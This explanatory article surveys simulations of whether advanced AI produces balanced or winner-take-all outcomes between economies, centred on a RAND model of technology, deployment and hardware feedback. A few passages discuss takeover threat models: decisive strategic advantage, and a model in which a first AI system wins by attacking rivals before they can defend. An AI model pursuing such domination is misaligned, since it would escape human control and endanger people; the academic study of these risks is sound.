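# Simulating whether advanced AI leads to balanced or winner-take-all outcomes

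## What the simulations ask and what counts as a stable outcome

Simulations of competition in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) start several actors with unequal AI and calculate how unequal they end up. The actors may be states, firms or households. The one ahead at the start is called the leader, and the one behind is called the follower. An outcome is balanced if several actors keep substantial shares of income or power, and winner-take-all if one actor holds nearly all of it. Much of this work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in these models means AI that can do all the work humans can.

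The dispute behind the models is whether AGI will spread as earlier technologies did. Followers have tended to catch up through copying, trade, publication or theft, which economists call diffusion. Sytsma (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, describes two camps in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. One expects rivals to invest and imitate until the lead is gone, and argues only about how long that takes. The other expects the leader to entrench itself, for instance because its AI speeds up the building of better AI, or because its income pays for hardware that the follower cannot afford. Sytsma calls this second outcome decisive economic advantage. The online essay *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* takes the second view with little reservation, arguing that if the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, the leader's advantage "can only grow as time goes on".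 A simulation can express both views as different values of the same few quantities, which shows what the two camps would have to measure, but it cannot settle which camp is right.

### Three levels, and how to measure the gap

Simulations of states usually measure national income, and the simplest have just two countries or blocs. Simulations of firms usually measure market share. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026), for example, proposes an artificial marketplace in which users choose among competing AI agents, with market share, customer retention and concentration as the outputs. Simulations of households track who receives the income when machines do much of the work, which depends heavily on who owns the machines.

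Power and income can be balanced at one level, such as between countries, but concentrated at another, such as among firms or households. Suppose two countries have equal incomes, but in each a single firm sells all the AI and a few families own that firm. The countries are balanced, but both markets are monopolies and most households have no claim on the profits. Conversely, a dozen firms could compete hard while all answering to the same government. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, considers the balance across levels, between AI firms and the state, and concludes that the United States does not have one.

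Power can also be balanced within a group while a wide gap remains between groups. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models a small economy of two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans. In equilibrium, the AI agents buy only from each other or from themselves, because either would gain by shifting any spending on human services to its own. The humans are left to trade with each other. *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation*, an online account of a simulated race to AGI, reports a similar pattern among the racers, with "winners take all" rather than one winner. The term "multipolar", commonly used for a world with several powerful actors, is therefore not very informative unless we know who counts as an actor.

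The choice of measure also matters, and it depends on the number of actors. With two actors a ratio is enough, and modellers often take its logarithm so that parity is zero and equal percentage changes count equally. A ratio of 100 to 1 gives the leader a 99 percent share. With many firms, economists use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' shares, so ten equal firms score 0.1 and a monopoly scores 1. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure for household income, runs from 0 when all households have the same to 1 when one has everything. It suits large populations, but with only two actors it cannot rise above one half, even if one has everything, so Gini figures from a two-country model and a household survey are not comparable.

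### The kinds of model

The most compact models use equations for how fast the gap between economies widens or narrows, rather than forecasting each economy separately. They calculate the gap over time from the size of the initial lead and the rates of diffusion, learning and investment. Since nobody knows these rates, researchers often run such a model thousands of times with randomly drawn values, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation, and report how often each result occurs. The random draws don't test assumptions that stay fixed in every run, such as Sytsma's assumptions that AGI substitutes perfectly for human labour and that nobody loses control of it.

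Game models focus on the actors' choices. The modeller lists the players, their options and what each player gets from every combination of choices, then looks for combinations that would be stable. Root (2026), also at RAND, models the geopolitical race as a game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and includes shared risks such as misuse and proliferation, which can give rivals a reason to cooperate. An older example is the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which competing teams trade safety for speed.

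Agent-based models calculate totals by adding up the results of interactions among many separate software agents, rather than by using an equation for the total. The modeller gives the agents rules of behaviour, such as cutting prices by 5 percent when stocks run too high, and lets them interact. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, describe each run as an if-then theorem: if agents start in these states and follow these rules, then after a given number of interactions they will be in those states. The run proves that the assumptions are sufficient for the result, but not that they hold anywhere.

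The best-known case is Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation from the 1960s. In the version that Axtell and Farmer reproduce, equal numbers of red and blue agents live on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent is content if at least three of its eight neighbours share its colour, and moves if not. Over time, large single-colour districts form, although no agent prefers them. Concentration can also arise without anyone intending it. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) presents a small model of benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models. At each step, a newcomer either publishes a new benchmark or picks an existing one, tending to choose popular ones and avoid worn-out ones. When new benchmarks appear more often, the field is much less concentrated in the long run, while a penalty on re-use has a smaller effect.

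Axtell and Farmer concede that the work needed to explore an agent-based model rises exponentially with the number of its parameters. They also note that data on individual agents are usually missing, so a modeller who wants a forecast has to invent plausible starting states for all of them.

Played exercises replace written decision rules with players' judgement. People play in workshops such as Intelligence Rising, which researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed for decision-makers in government and industry. Language models can also play. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), they choose in every round between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game. An attack ended 65 percent of the baseline games and all of the games with a fixed last round. The input to a played exercise is a briefing or a prompt, and the output is a record of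 moves, along with written reasoning when the players are language models. Because nobody has written down how the players decide, it is harder to trace a result to any one assumption.

### A toy example

As an illustration that describes no real pair of countries, let x be the logarithm of the leader's income divided by the follower's, so that x = 0 is parity, and let x change at the rate ax per year. If a is −0.14, a catch-up rate that Sytsma uses as an example for a technology gap, the log gap halves about every five years. If a is +0.14, the log gap doubles about every five years, and a leader who starts 10% richer is 100 times richer after just under 28 years.

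Adding catch-up that strengthens as the gap widens, because a follower far behind has more to copy, changes the rate to ax − cx³, where a and c are both 0.14. Near parity, the second term is negligible and the lead grows. At x = 1, the two terms cancel and the gap stays there, with the leader earning about 2.7 times the follower's income, or 73 percent of the total.

| Leader's income as a multiple of the follower's | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
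|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (a = −0.14) | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Runaway (a = +0.14) | 1.11 | 1.50 | 5.2 | about 790 |
| Lasting bounded gap (a = c = 0.14) | 1.11 | 1.46 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

After ten years, the runaway gap and the bounded gap are almost the same, at 1.50 and 1.46, because the term that determines the outcome has had little effect so far. A decade of good income data would show that the lead was growing but not where it would stop.

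The difference between the two is also partly one of degree. The gap settles where x equals the square root of a/c, so weaker catch-up means a larger final gap. When c is 0.0066, the gap settles at a ratio of 100 to 1, which for most purposes is winner-take-all. Sytsma makes the same point about his own, much larger model. He says that if catch-up strengthened as the gap widened, gaps that grow without limit would instead settle at a very large but finite size.

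### What "stable" means

Game theorists usually take a stable outcome to mean a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Such an equilibrium may not last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a game in which two players receive 2 each if both pick the first option and 1 each otherwise. Both picking the second option is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets 1. But switching doesn't lower the player's payoff either, so a population of such players can drift, and the first option spreads as soon as two switchers meet and get 2 each.

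In dynamic systems, a stable equilibrium is a state the system returns to after a small disturbance. In the toy example with a at +0.14, exact parity is an equilibrium because a gap of zero does not change, but it is unstable because even the slightest lead grows. In the version with added catch-up, the gap at x = 1 is stable, and a small disturbance to it shrinks by half in about two and a half years.

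Biologists added a test for strategies that persist in an evolving population. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it meets two conditions. First, no rare newcomer scores better against it than it scores against itself. Second, if a newcomer scores equally well, the strategy does better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against its own kind. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium, but many Nash equilibria fail the test, and some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

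None of these definitions requires a stable outcome to be fair or to serve the players' welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Universal defection meets all three definitions, even though everyone would be better off under universal cooperation. This result depends on the setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when players meet only their neighbours on a grid and the temptation to defect is small, cooperators and defectors coexist in a repeating cycle.

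A winner-take-all state can also be stable. The runaway case is stable when measured by the leader's share of income instead of the log gap, because the share climbs towards 100 percent and recovers after a modest setback. Only a shock large enough to put the follower in front would change the result, and the former follower would then run away instead. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a simulated market in which competing language models imitated one another, tried to differentiate themselves and settled into a winner-takes-all pattern, while overall product quality improved.

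A natural way to test whether the end state depends on the starting state is to run the simulation from opposite starting states. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) does this with 30 language-model agents under identical rules. In one set of runs, all 30 begin in a single group around a randomly chosen centre. In the other, each begins on its own and may volunteer to become a centre. If both sets reached the same end state, that would suggest the rules determine the outcome. If each stayed near its starting state, that would suggest the outcome depends on how the agents were first arranged.

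Whether balance is desirable is contested. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a future in which the powerful actors are AI systems, one in ten of which has values in line with humanity's. A single winner would then have a one-in-ten chance of being friendly to people, while in a large population a tenth of the AIs would be on humanity's side and could join coalitions. The two philosophers tentatively prefer the large population, but accept that lasting conflict among many AIs could destroy humanity as a bystander, and that enough conflict would change their view.

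### Decisive strategic advantage

An economic simulation that ends in winner-take-all does not by itself show that the winner could rule the others, because income is not the same as power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead, in technology and otherwise, "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require safety from every present and future attack, not just the ability to threaten destruction. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's income might still prevent the leader from dominating if it had a working nuclear deterrent.

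Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model power more directly, by comparing durations. In their model, the first AI wins outright if it can prepare and carry out an attack in less time than its rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to mount a defence. With an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, all in the same unit and with modest random variation, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag is 15 and the attack time is 30, the probability of a single winner falls to about 0.3 percent. The result depends almost entirely on these three durations, and nobody has observed any of them.

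Some funders have asked for more of this work. In 2023 the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, invited proposals for multi-agent simulations and game theory aimed at safe multipolar scenarios, as one of three areas sharing $1–1.2 million a year. It has since funded a computational model of multipolar behaviour meant for testing policy proposals. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, with a deadline in October 2026, still aims for a safe multipolar world but covers coordination tools and distributed oversight, and no longer mentions simulations. Google DeepMind and several partners are offering up to $10 million through a larger call, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which includes virtual marketplaces and simulated ecosystems. It concerns the behaviour of large populations of AI agents, which bears only indirectly on rivalry between states.

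## How a lead between two economies grows or fades

In Sytsma's model of two rival economies, feedback among technology, deployment, hardware and income either closes a lead or widens it. Sytsma calls a temporary head start a first-mover advantage. A decisive economic advantage is one that feedback keeps widening, so that the follower cannot restore balance within a useful time by any policy open to it, barring a large outside shock. Whether a head start becomes decisive depends on what the economies do afterwards, so a big one can fade and a small one can become decisive. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers a similar route to dominance, through growth alone. In this section, an outcome is balanced if the two economies return to equal income per person.

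### The parts of the income gap

Each economy makes a single good from capital and labour, and labour includes people and AI systems. As in the toy example, Sytsma measures every gap as the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, but he breaks the income gap, Δy, into parts.

The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how much a unit of labour produces, whether human or AI. The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how much labour each economy has per person once its working AI systems are counted. The capital gap, Δκ, covers machines, buildings and other equipment not specific to AI. These three add up to the income gap:

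Δy = α·Δκ + (1 − α)·(Δx + Δz)

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. The hardware gap, Δh, covers chips, data centres and energy. It is not a separate term in the sum, but it limits how much AI an economy can run.

Suppose the leader's technology is twice as productive as the follower's, and its AI systems do the work of one extra worker per person, while the follower's do the work of a third of a worker. Labour per person is then 2 in the leader's economy and 1.33 in the follower's, a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying this by the technology ratio of 2 gives the leader a combined advantage of 3. With equal capital per person, the leader's income is about 2.2 times the follower's. Once the leader has built up three times as much capital per person, its income is three times as high.

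Gaps in AI capability, deployment and infrastructure need not move together. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost, despite US export controls. Sytsma argues that efficiency gains like this can close the capability gap without closing the deployment gap, and that they do nothing to close the infrastructure gap.

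### The equations of motion

Three equations give the yearly change in the technology, deployment and hardware gaps. The one for technology is:

yearly change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

The term φ is the leader's head start in technology, which comes from causes outside the model. It lasts for a set period and then fades. The term with β represents learning from deployment, since running AI at scale produces data and experience that improve it. Only AI that is running produces these, so the model uses the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. If β is 0.2, a deployment lead of 10 percent adds about 2 percentage points a year to the technology lead.

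The coefficient λx combines two opposing effects. Diffusion shrinks the technology gap, while self-reinforcement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, widens it. If diffusion is stronger, λx is negative and a technology lead fades unless something else sustains it. If self-reinforcement is stronger, λx is positive.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the two forces separately. The follower advances partly through its own research, which grows more productive as its AI improves, and partly through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap every month. Gan sets that fraction at 10.6 percent, so diffusion alone would halve the gap in about six and a half months, compared with about five years at the Sytsma rate used in the toy example. The two rates describe different things. Gan's is for the best AI models and was fitted to the judgements of a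 forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, while Sytsma's is for the technology of whole economies. Even so, they show how much the speed of catching up depends on whether the follower needs to copy an AI model or a way of producing things.

The equation for deployment is:

yearly change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

The term ξ is again a temporary head start, which might come from lighter regulation or better-organised firms. The term with ρ represents the added adoption by businesses as better technology makes AI cheaper and more reliable. Sytsma assumes that λz is negative, because followers imitate, buy licences and build up their own suppliers, while the leader's market gradually saturates. The last term, the hardware limit, is zero until the deployment lead exceeds the hardware lead, and then it pulls deployment back with strength τ.

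A weakness of this limit is that it compares leads rather than quantities. If both economies have the same amount of hardware, Δh is zero and the brake acts on any deployment lead, whether chips are scarce or plentiful.

The equation for hardware is:

yearly change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The head start is ψ, and μ is the rate at which a richer leader turns its income into a growing hardware lead. Sytsma scales μ so that 0.1 corresponds to a wartime-style mobilisation that puts about 10 percent of national income a year into AI infrastructure. When λh is negative, the hardware lead erodes as the follower builds its own plants and finds other suppliers.

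### Four cases

Sytsma analyses the model in four cases, which combine fast or slow capital adjustment with slack or binding hardware. Hardware is binding when the deployment lead is larger than the hardware lead, and slack otherwise. A single simulated rivalry can move from slack to binding hardware and back.

When capital is fast, investors keep adding it until its return falls to its cost. A productivity lead then attracts capital in proportion, and if capital costs the same in both economies, the income gap is Δx + Δz. When capital is slow, each economy builds it from savings, and the capital gap moves towards the income gap at the rate old capital wears out, between 7 and 12 percent a year. Sytsma offers the two regimes as upper and lower bounds, with real economies between them.

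| | Hardware slack | Hardware binding |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | Technology and deployment feed each other, and income follows at once | Hardware caps deployment, and income pays for more hardware |
| Slow capital | The same loop, but income follows with a delay | The same loop, but with less income to reinvest while capital lags |

### When parity is unstable

Once the head starts have faded, φ, ξ and ψ are zero and parity is an equilibrium. This equilibrium can be unstable in three ways.

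If technology is self-reinforcing (λx is positive), parity is unstable in all four cases. Learning never shrinks the technology lead of an economy that is ahead in everything, so that lead grows by at least λx·Δx a year, whatever happens to hardware or capital. Sytsma's main text associates an intelligence explosion with the stricter condition that λx outweighs the decay in deployment, but a footnote clarifies that any positive λx is enough.

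Whether λx is positive today is an empirical question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates something close to λx. The estimates test for self-sustaining acceleration, in which technology's percentage growth rate rises as it becomes more advanced, even without more human researchers or computing power. This is also the condition for a lead to widen between two otherwise identical developers who never copy each other.

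They find that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate of the productivity gain per point since coding agents appeared is about 9 percent, and rising. On those figures, from September 2026, λx would be negative even before any copying. But the estimate is for AI research, while Sytsma's λx describes an economy's technology as a whole.

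**The deployment flywheel.** Parity can be unstable even when λx and λz are both negative, because better technology leads to more deployment, which produces more learning and so better technology. To find how strong this loop must be to make parity unstable while hardware is slack, we can hold the technology gap at 1 and let deployment settle. Each year, better technology adds ρ to the deployment gap and imitation removes |λz| times the gap, where |λz| is λz without its minus sign. The deployment gap settles where these are equal, at ρ/|λz|.

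Learning from that much extra deployment adds βρ/|λz| a year to the technology gap, while diffusion removes |λx|. The technology gap grows if learning adds more than diffusion removes, which is the case when

βρ > λx·λz

The left side multiplies the two links of the flywheel, and the right side multiplies the two forces that slow it. If either link is missing, there is no flywheel. Cunningham and colleagues use the same rule for much larger feedback networks, where the strength of each loop is the product of its links.

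**The hardware reinvestment loop.** Once hardware binds, the leader's wish to deploy more makes no difference, so ρ and λz drop out. A different loop takes over, in which income pays for hardware, hardware allows more AI to run, and running it improves the technology. Hold the technology gap at 1 again, with fast capital. The income gap is now 1 + Δh, because the hardware gap determines how much AI is really at work. Reinvestment adds μ(1 + Δh) to the hardware gap each year and catch-up removes |λh|·Δh, so the gap settles at μ/(|λh| − μ). Multiplying by β gives the yearly learning, and this exceeds diffusion when

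βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

If μ is larger than |λh|, the hardware gap never settles, because the leader converts its income into new hardware leads faster than the follower can erode them. Parity is then unstable however fast technology diffuses. A chip shortage slows the leader's deployment, but it can also protect the leader, because only the richer economy can afford to build the capacity to overcome it.

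### The illustrative cases worked by hand

Sytsma gives four sets of values to show what outcomes the equations can produce. All four have fast capital and the same six-month head start, which alone puts the leader about 28 percent ahead in technology, in deployment and in hardware. He chose the values to satisfy the conditions that define each case, so the results are not evidence of which case is likely. They can be used to check the conditions and how fast each gap changes.

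| Case | Hardware slack: βρ and λx·λz | Hardware binding: βμ and λx·(λh + μ) | Eventual course of the log income gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625, stable | 0.0005 < 0.06, stable | Halves about every 3 years |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, unstable | 0.01 < 0.015, stable | Halves about every 32 years |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, unstable | 0.09 > 0.02, unstable | Doubles about every 4.5 years |
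| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 > −0.01, unstable | 0.015 > 0.005, unstable | Doubles about every 5 years |

In the scaling wall scenario, AI stops improving much and every lead decays at 25 percent a year. Learning (0.05) and the effect of technology on deployment (0.1) are both weak. Their product is 0.005, less than a twelfth of the 0.0625 threshold (0.25 × 0.25) above which parity would become unstable, so parity is stable by a wide margin.

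The development flywheel has fairly fast decay too, at 20 percent a year for technology, deployment and hardware, but β and ρ are both 0.9. If hardware stayed slack, the log gap would double every year. It can't stay slack for long, because the deployment lead grows much faster than income can pay for hardware. The reinvestment loop then determines how fast the gap grows, and the doubling time lengthens to about four and a half years. Most of the divergence in this case therefore comes from reinvestment, even though the case is named for development. Each doubling of the log gap squares the income ratio, so a leader with 1.5 times the follower's income would have 2.25 times after one doubling, about 5 times after two and about 26 times after three. Sytsma says nobody has evidence on how large β or ρ would be for AGI.

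In the intelligence explosion, learning and the effects on deployment are both weak, at 0.1 each, but λx is +0.1. The reinvestment rate is 0.15, high enough for the hardware lead to stay ahead of the deployment lead, so hardware ends up slack. The gap doubles at about the same pace as in the flywheel, although the two economies differ in almost every other way.

**A bottleneck can preserve balance.** In the case Sytsma calls the stable gap, decay is a moderate 15 percent a year throughout, with β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. While hardware is slack, the flywheel is more than three times as strong as it needs to be to make parity unstable. Once hardware limits the deployment lead, the reinvestment loop takes over, but it is too weak to keep the gap growing. Removing the bottleneck, for instance by giving the leader abundant chips, would turn slow convergence into divergence.

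The name is slightly misleading, because the stable state here is parity. The gap shrinks, but so slowly that about two thirds of it remains after the 20 years Sytsma simulates. Catch-up grows only in proportion to the gap, so once the head start has faded, these equations can't produce a gap that neither closes nor grows without limit, like the one in the toy example, except exactly on the dividing line.

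The balance is also fragile. If β and μ are each 20 percent higher, βμ rises to 0.0144 and the other side falls to 0.0135, which makes parity unstable. In practice this hardly matters, because the gap would then take almost 190 years to double. Sytsma varied the key parameters of each case by 20 percent and found the same kind of outcome in at least 80 of 81 runs. That is consistent with such slow change, since over a 20-year run a gap that shrinks very slowly looks much the same as one that grows very slowly. But the unstable case meets only one of his two definitions of a decisive economic advantage. It meets the formal one, which covers any lead that grows by itself, but not the verbal one, because the follower would have almost 190 years to respond.

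A more serious doubt is that Sytsma leaves out any direct effect of hardware on technology. In his model, more chips improve AI only by allowing more of it to be deployed. He calls the direct effect important but hard to separate from the others. Cunningham and colleagues include it, with computing power used both to train models and to run the experiments behind new methods. Once hardware is the limiting factor, adding this effect to Sytsma's technology equation would be the same as raising β. The gap between the economies would stop being stable if the two together exceeded 0.3, and β is already 0.2, so the bottleneck preserves balance only if the leader's extra chips contribute little to research.

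### Why slow capital delays divergence but does not prevent it

With slack hardware, capital does not appear in the equations for technology or deployment, so it cannot affect whether those gaps grow. It only affects how quickly they show up in income. With depreciation of 10 percent a year, the capital gap closes about half the distance to its target every ten years. In the intelligence explosion, this lag leaves the log income gap about a fifth smaller than it would be with fast capital, equivalent to a delay of a little over a year and a half.

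When hardware is binding, slow capital does not move the dividing line between convergence and divergence, even though income pays for the hardware. Sytsma writes that stability in this case "no longer has a simple interpretation", and his appendix lists several conditions for it. But one of these conditions is the reinvestment inequality from the fast-capital case multiplied by a positive number, and when λx is negative the others follow from it. On the dividing line the gaps don't change, so even slow capital has time to catch up.

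Away from the line, slow capital makes leads grow and fade more slowly. With 10 percent depreciation, the doubling time in the flywheel case rises from about four and a half years to six, and the log gap in the stable-gap case takes about 45 years to halve instead of 32. A follower therefore has more time to respond to a growing lead but waits longer for a fading one to disappear.

### If AI does not fully replace human labour

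All these results assume that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. An AI agent that does the work of four people always adds four workers' worth of labour, no matter how many agents are already running or how few people work alongside them, so human labour is never a bottleneck. Sytsma justifies this assumption with the usual definitions of AGI.

Sytsma's earlier report, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), suggests how much the assumption matters. It compares an "Agent World", where AI can fully replace workers and researchers, with a "Tool World", where it only assists them. Averaged over the simulations, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster between 2025 and 2045. The advantage reaches 25 points or more by 2045 where AI agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, but is much smaller where replacement is partial. Sytsma acknowledges that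 part of the difference follows from how the two worlds are defined, because human population growth holds back Tool World.

In an appendix to the 2026 report, Sytsma relaxes the assumption that human and AI labour are perfect substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other, and is infinite for perfect substitutes. The main result is a formula for how much an economy's effective labour rises when it deploys 1 percent more AI. If σ is 2, effective labour rises by about 0.24 percent when AI does a tenth as much work as people, 0.5 percent when it does as much, and 0.91 percent when it does a hundred times as much.

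Feedback loops that run through deployment weaken in proportion to this number, so they are weak while people do most of the work and approach full strength as AI takes over. Parity could therefore be stable at first and unstable later, even if β, ρ and μ stay the same. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution would change the timing and size of a decisive advantage but would not rule one out. He does not claim that imperfect substitution always weakens the leader. At low levels of deployment it can strengthen the leader, since with perfect substitutes the first of those three figures would be only 0.09 percent.

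This conclusion holds only if σ is above 1. If σ is 0.5, the same formula gives 0.5 percent when AI and people do equal amounts of work, but only 0.01 percent when AI does a hundred times as much, because some human work is then indispensable however much AI is added. If two economies both use AI heavily, a deployment lead would therefore add almost nothing to the income gap, and so to the income available for hardware. A technology lead would still have its full effect on the income gap, so self-reinforcing technology could still make the two incomes diverge.

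## What thousands of simulated rivalries show

The four cases in the previous section used values chosen to produce particular outcomes. Sytsma also ran the same equations with random values to simulate 4,000 rivalries, each lasting 20 years. Each run draws a value for every parameter independently, with all values in the parameter's range equally likely, and keeps it fixed for the full 20 years.

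He sets by hand how long the leader's head start lasts before it fades (3, 6, 12 or 24 months) and whether capital adjusts fast or slowly. That makes eight combinations, and the published percentages are consistent with 500 runs of each.

In this section, an outcome is balanced if parity is stable, so that incomes per person eventually meet. It is winner-take-all if the leader reaches 100 times the follower's income per person within the 20 years. Reaching that ratio from parity takes a growth advantage of about 26 percentage points a year. If the two populations were equal and the leader spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, one year of that spending would equal ten years of the follower's output.

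### Where the ranges come from

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology feedback (λx) | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of research knowledge at the low end, forecasts of automated AI research at the high end |
| Decay of deployment leads (λz) | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| Decay of hardware leads (λh) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| Reinvestment of income in hardware (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 | Current cloud spending at the low end, wartime-style mobilisation at the high end |
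| Learning from deployment (β) and effect of technology on deployment (ρ) | 0 to 1 each | No precedent, so deliberately wide |
| Strength of the hardware limit (τ) | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent, so deliberately wide |
| Yearly wear on capital | 0.07 to 0.12 | National accounts |
| Head start in technology, deployment and hardware (φ, ξ, ψ) | 0 to 1 each | Deliberately wide |

Some of these are reasonably well supported by evidence. Smartphone adoption took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent, a chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, and cloud companies spend about $410 billion a year on infrastructure, roughly 0.4 percent of world output. But there is no historical data on the feedbacks that matter most for AGI, as Sytsma acknowledges.

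Two of the choices favour balance. First, leads in deployment and hardware always decay unless something adds to them, which rules out, for example, network effects strong enough to make a deployment lead grow by itself. Second, the reinvestment rate never exceeds 0.1, while hardware leads decay at a rate of 0.1 or more, so the leader in the sample never turns income into new hardware leads faster than the follower can erode them. The hand-picked intelligence explosion case used a reinvestment rate of 0.15, above the sampled range.

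The head starts, however, can be very large. An average draw adds 0.5 a year to each log gap. With fast capital, and before any feedback or catch-up, this makes the leader about 28 percent richer over three months and more than seven times as rich over two years.

Most of the results depend on the range for technology feedback. For the low end, Sytsma starts from a standard assumption that research knowledge loses 15 percent of its value a year, and allows for catch-up twice as fast. For the high end, he uses estimates by Eth and Davidson (2025) of what would happen if AI automated AI research. Software progress has recently been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, a log growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Automation might multiply that rate by three to six. He uses four, which gives the leader an extra 4.2 a year over a rival without automated research. He then assumes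 that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that rivals' copying leaves a quarter of the resulting lead. Multiplying 4.2 by these two fractions gives 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

The problem with this calculation is that it gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, whereas λx is the number by which the existing gap is multiplied to get that speed. The two are equal only when the log technology gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as productive. At a log gap of 4 and a λx of 0.5, the log gap grows by 2 a year, almost four times the speed that Sytsma derived. Correcting this would make the log gap grow linearly instead of exponentially, but it would not remove the winner-take-all outcomes, since a leader gaining a steady 0.53 a year would have a hundredfold technology lead in just under nine years.

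### The results

| Head start | Capital | Parity stable (%) | Slow divergence (%) | Hundredfold gap by year 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
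| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

Across the eight rows, parity is stable in 844 runs, 2,024 runs reach a hundredfold gap, and 1,132 diverge by less than that. Each row has 500 runs, so chance can move a share by three or four percentage points, and the small differences in the stable column are not evidence of a real difference between rows.

Sytsma reports that in the slowly diverging runs, the leader's average advantage at year 20 is about 30 percent. This figure is probably a median or an average of the log gaps. It cannot be an ordinary average, because he also reports that lowering the threshold from a hundredfold gap to a fiftyfold one would add about one percentage point to the share of runs that reach it. In those 40 or so additional runs, the leader is at least 50 times richer, which would by itself raise the group's mean ratio to at least 2.7. The 30 percent still describes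 a typical run in this group well enough, so many rivalries that count as divergent would look fairly even after 20 years.

A longer head start makes divergence more severe but not more frequent. With fast capital, 58 percent of diverging runs reach a hundredfold gap when the head start is three months, and 79 percent do when it is two years. The frequency stays the same because the equations' conditions for stability depend on the strengths of the feedbacks and not on the size of the lead, so with the same feedbacks, small and large leads either both fade or both grow. This would hold for any parameter ranges. In a model where the follower could no longer catch up beyond a certain gap, perhaps because its best researchers emigrated, a short head start could fade while a long one became permanent.

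Slow capital lowers the hundredfold share by between 4 and 11 points, because fewer runs get there in time.

### What drives the hundredfold gaps

Sytsma attributes 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps, or 96 percent, to an intelligence explosion, 80 to reinvesting income in hardware, and 2 to the flywheel between technology and deployment. The intelligence explosion category includes every run with a positive λx, however small. A run with a λx of 0.01 and very strong learning from deployment is therefore included, even though learning causes nearly all of the gap. Sytsma acknowledges that other feedbacks may contribute to the runs in this category. Self-reinforcing technology was thus present in 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps, but it must have been the main cause in a smaller share.

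The flywheel is rare because deployment almost always runs into the hardware limit before the flywheel can carry a run to a hundredfold gap, and reinvestment then takes over. Sytsma describes the flywheel's conditions as a narrow region of the parameter space, but with these ranges the inequality from the previous section, βρ > λx·λz, holds in about 86 percent of the draws with a negative λx. The finding therefore depends on how well Sytsma has modelled the hardware limit, which doesn't account for chip scarcity.

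Hundredfold gaps also develop faster with self-reinforcing technology. They take about 10 years on average, and Sytsma notes in a summary of the work that a few take only three. Without self-reinforcing technology, the median is about 14.5 years. Both figures exclude runs that would have needed more than 20 years. Of the roughly 650 runs that diverge without self-reinforcing technology, only about one in eight reaches a hundredfold gap within 20 years, so the 14.5-year median describes only the fastest of them.

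### How much the ranges decide in advance

Any positive λx makes parity unstable. Positive values cover 0.50 of the 0.80-wide range, so 62.5 percent of the draws, or about 2,500 runs, diverge by construction. All 844 stable runs must come from the remaining 1,500 or so, of which they make up 56 percent. Sytsma writes that "most parameter draws produce divergent dynamics", but balance is the more common result when technology is not self-reinforcing.

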